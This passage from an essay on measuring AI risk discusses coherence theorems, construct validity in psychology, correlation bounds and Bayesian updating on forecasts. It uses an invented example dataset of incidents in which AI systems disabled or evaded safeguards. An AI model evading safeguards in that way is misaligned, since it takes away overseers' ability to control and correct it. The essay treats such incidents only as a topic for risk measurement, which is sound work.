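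It is tempting to go further and rate a whole network by how well its parts fit together. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no such rating can work in general. They compare two sets of three claims. Before anyone hears a report, all three claims in each set have a 5 percent chance of being true together, but the sets differ in how many claims are likely to be false:

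| | None false | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Three independent sources now report that the claims are true, one source for each claim. Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. A low x means a reliable source. The probability that all three claims are true is then

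$$P=\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3}$$

where each a is the starting probability that the stated number of claims is false. With reliable sources, for which x is .1, the result is 61 percent for set A and 65 percent for set B. With poor sources, for which x is .5, it is 17 percent for A and 15 percent for B. Good sources are very unlikely to make two mistakes at once, so set B's 70 percent chance of two false claims hardly matters. With poor sources two mistakes are quite possible, and that 70 percent becomes a serious weakness.

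The claims are the same in both cases, so any rating based only on how well they fit together must rank A and B the same way in both, and will be wrong in one. Olsson proved a similar theorem about two witnesses who give identical reports. For AI indicators, this means that nobody can convert how well a set of findings fit together into a level of confidence without also knowing how reliable the measures are.

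Bovens and Hartmann reply that the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* counts one set as more coherent than another only if it scores higher at every level of source reliability, which leaves some pairs unranked. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, on almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. Lydia McGrew argues that investigators should ask how strongly the evidence as a whole supports some further hypothesis, not whether every report is true.

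McGrew's question is the relevant one here because it asks how much the three signs in the earlier example raise the probability that the systems can do research without people. Independent signs that are somewhat reliable do raise it, even if they aren't all accurate in every detail. The theorems rule out a general score for coherence, but they don't affect that calculation.

### Correlations without a theory

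Psychologists who study well-being have relied heavily on coherence because they have no criterion for how well a person's life is going. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) examine the psychologists' methods and consider the logic of construct validation defensible. They compare it to how scientists, in Chang's account, refined thermometers and the concept of temperature together. Researchers can trust a measure if it starts from a plausible theory, people's answers behave as though they reflect one thing, and the scores fit with what is already known from elsewhere.

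Some critics argue that, in practice, researchers avoid theory and settle for correlations that seem plausible. One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire. A single factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in people's answers. The early evidence included a correlation of .43 between scores on the scale and ratings from interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois. Psychologists regarded that correlation as adequate.

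Almost any pattern of correlations can be called "plausible". A correlation with income may count in favour of a measure of well-being, but one thing researchers want to learn from the measure is whether money makes people better off. Alexandrova and Haybron imagine two measures that both correlate with money, relationships, health and work. Relationships matter more than money on one measure and less on the other. Both could pass as valid, although at most one has the correlations right, and only a theory of well-being can decide between them.

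Statistical selection can also remove what matters most. The designers of another questionnaire, PANAS, started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to shorten it. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and calm. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also check whether a measure captures what is important about its construct. They do not estimate how common the problem is, but both of their examples are very widely used questionnaires.

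An index of AI risk could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one index tracks spending on computing and another tracks the defects that reviewers miss. Both would probably rise as AI develops, and both would have plausible correlations with other measures. But a company that spends heavily and reviews its work carefully would score high on the first index and low on the second. To choose between them, designers need a theory of how harm happens.

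Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, consider whether construct validation can answer people who doubt that anyone can measure well-being. They liken instruments that agree with each other to independent eyewitnesses, and accept that such agreement is some reason for confidence. But they conclude that it cannot persuade someone who thinks that only philosophical argument, not data, can determine what well-being is. For that person, no pattern of correlations could show that a questionnaire measures the right thing.

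This objection applies less to AI research capacity, since most people would revise their idea of it given evidence about what the systems can do. It applies more to the oversight gap. Records can show how much oversight AI research gets, but how much it needs depends partly on how much risk people will accept, which correlations cannot determine.

### From the construct to the event

Even a well-supported measure may predict poorly. Implicit bias tests, for example, infer people's attitudes from how quickly they sort names, faces and words. Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests – the case of implicit social cognition*, reports that the tests' predictive validity appears to be low and that psychologists still disagree about what implicit bias is. Feest argues that psychologists need not give up the construct, because a test can measure part of it and researchers can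 improve the test and the construct together. That is reasonable advice for a research programme but less comforting for a warning system, since a test could remain a defensible measure of something while predicting behaviour poorly. Psychologists could at least discover that the tests predict poorly, because they can observe discriminatory behaviour.

The mathematics of correlation shows how much can be lost between a measure and an outcome. Let x be an indicator, y an accepted measure of the construct and z the outcome. If x and y correlate at a, and y and z correlate at b, the correlation between x and z must lie in the range

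$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The formula follows from the partial correlation formula, because the correlation between x and z after accounting for y must lie between −1 and 1.

| Indicator and construct measure (a) | Construct measure and outcome (b) | Possible correlation of indicator and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| .7 | .7 | −.02 to 1 |
| .9 | .9 | .62 to 1 |
| .9 | .3 | −.15 to .69 |
| 1 | unknown | −1 to 1 |

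An indicator can correlate at .7 with a third measure, and that measure at .7 with the outcome, even if the indicator and the outcome are unrelated. Most psychologists would consider both correlations strong. For example, suppose pupils' marks in mathematics and languages are unrelated and equally spread out. Each will correlate at about .71 with the total of the two, because each contributes half of the variance in the total. Using mathematics marks to predict language marks because both correlate with the total would work no better than chance.

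If x and y have a positive correlation a, and y and z have a positive correlation b, the correlation between x and z is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Test X in the 1955 article correlated .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale. X would therefore be certain to correlate positively with a third quantity, such as whether students later sought treatment, only if the Taylor scale correlated with that quantity at more than .73.

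A defender can reply that these are extreme cases. If the indicator is related to the outcome only through the construct, their correlation will be ab, which is .49 when a and b are both .7. Assuming so is often a sensible first guess, but it is an assumption about causes, and the two correlations cannot confirm it. For example, training a system on practice versions of a test could raise its score for reasons unrelated to how it behaves elsewhere.

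When the outcome has never happened, the correlation b between the construct and the outcome is unknown, and the data place no bound on it. Improving the indicator doesn't help, because even a perfect measure of the construct would correlate with the outcome at exactly b.

The three signs lead to the same difficulty. Suppose the event can happen only if AI systems can do research without people, and let q be the probability that this capacity leads to the event. Then

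$$P(\text{event})=P(\text{capacity})\times q$$

Three independent signs raise the first factor from 10 to 88 percent, and three dependent ones raise it to 31 percent, but neither set changes q. After three independent signs, the probability of the event is about 0.9 percent if q is 1 percent and about 44 percent if q is 50 percent.

The signs are still useful because they change how large q must be to justify a response. If missing the event is 20 times as bad as responding needlessly, people should respond once the event's probability exceeds 1 in 21. Before the signs appear, this requires q to be above 48 percent. After three independent signs, q need only be above about 5 percent. Agreement among measures could therefore persuade someone who thinks the link is weak but not negligible to take a minor precaution. No amount of agreement would persuade someone who thinks q is 1 percent, because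 even certainty about the capacity would leave the event's probability at 1 percent.

### Supporting the missing link

Evidence about q has to come from something other than the fit between measures. Investigators can sometimes get it by separately testing parts of the mechanism that is supposed to connect the construct to the event. A company could plant known defects in AI-written code, randomly assign some reviewers twice as much code as others, and count how many defects each group misses. This would show how quickly review deteriorates as AI output grows. The company could also give some research teams less computing power than others to find out how much a chip shortage slows research done by AI systems.

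Such experiments cover only the conditions that people can create now. Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340 degrees. Scientists estimated higher temperatures from the amount of ice an object melted, the time it took to cool or the expansion of a piece of platinum. According to NYU, each method relied on some law keeping the same form at temperatures where nobody had checked it. Likewise, an experiment in which reviewers face twice the usual amount of code may be a poor guide to what happens when they face a hundred times as much.

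Milder events of the same kind are another source, because some of them have already happened. Suppose investigators have forty observations, each covering one company for three months, and that in twelve of them an AI system disabled or evaded a safeguard. These numbers are invented:

| | Incident followed | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| High reading beforehand | 9 | 7 |
| Low reading beforehand | 3 | 21 |

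High readings came before 75 percent of the incidents and before 25 percent of the periods without one, so a high reading is three times as likely when an incident is coming. We have no such ratio for catastrophes. If the same ratio held for the severe event, it would barely justify the cheap response for someone who initially put its probability at 2 percent, since that required a ratio of about 2.5. But with so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 6, and observations from the same company are not really independent.

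The more serious doubt is that mild and severe events may have different causes. A factory with few sprained ankles may still have a dangerous boiler. An incident in which an AI system evades a safeguard seems closer to a loss of supervision than, say, one in which it gives a customer wrong information. Investigators could strengthen the case by showing that the indicator predicts the more serious incidents at least as well as the trivial ones. If its predictions got worse as the incidents became more serious, that would be reason to distrust it about the worst ones.

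Theories about the event also make forecasts about what should happen on the way to it. Suppose one theory holds that AI progress will become self-sustaining, and that an investigator gives it a 10 percent chance of being true. It makes five independent forecasts for the coming year, such as how much faster research will go at companies with more automation, and gives each an 80 percent chance. A rival theory, on which progress soon slows, gives each forecast a 50 percent chance. If all five come true, the odds in favour of the first theory rise by a factor of

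$$\left(\frac{.80}{.50}\right)^5\approx 10.5$$

and its probability rises from 10 to about 54 percent. If the rival had given each forecast a 75 percent chance, the same five successes would raise the probability only to about 13 percent. A forecast that benchmark scores will keep rising is of little use here, because almost every theory implies it. Forecasts about whether missed defects will increase, or whether a shortage of chips will hold research back, are more useful because people disagree about them.

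Confirmed forecasts can make q more probable than it seemed, but waiting for them leaves less time to act. Suppose the event requires four steps in order, each with a 50 percent chance of happening if the one before it has happened. The event's probability is about 6 percent at the start and 50 percent after the third step. If each step takes six months, waiting for the third step cuts the time to respond from two years to six months.
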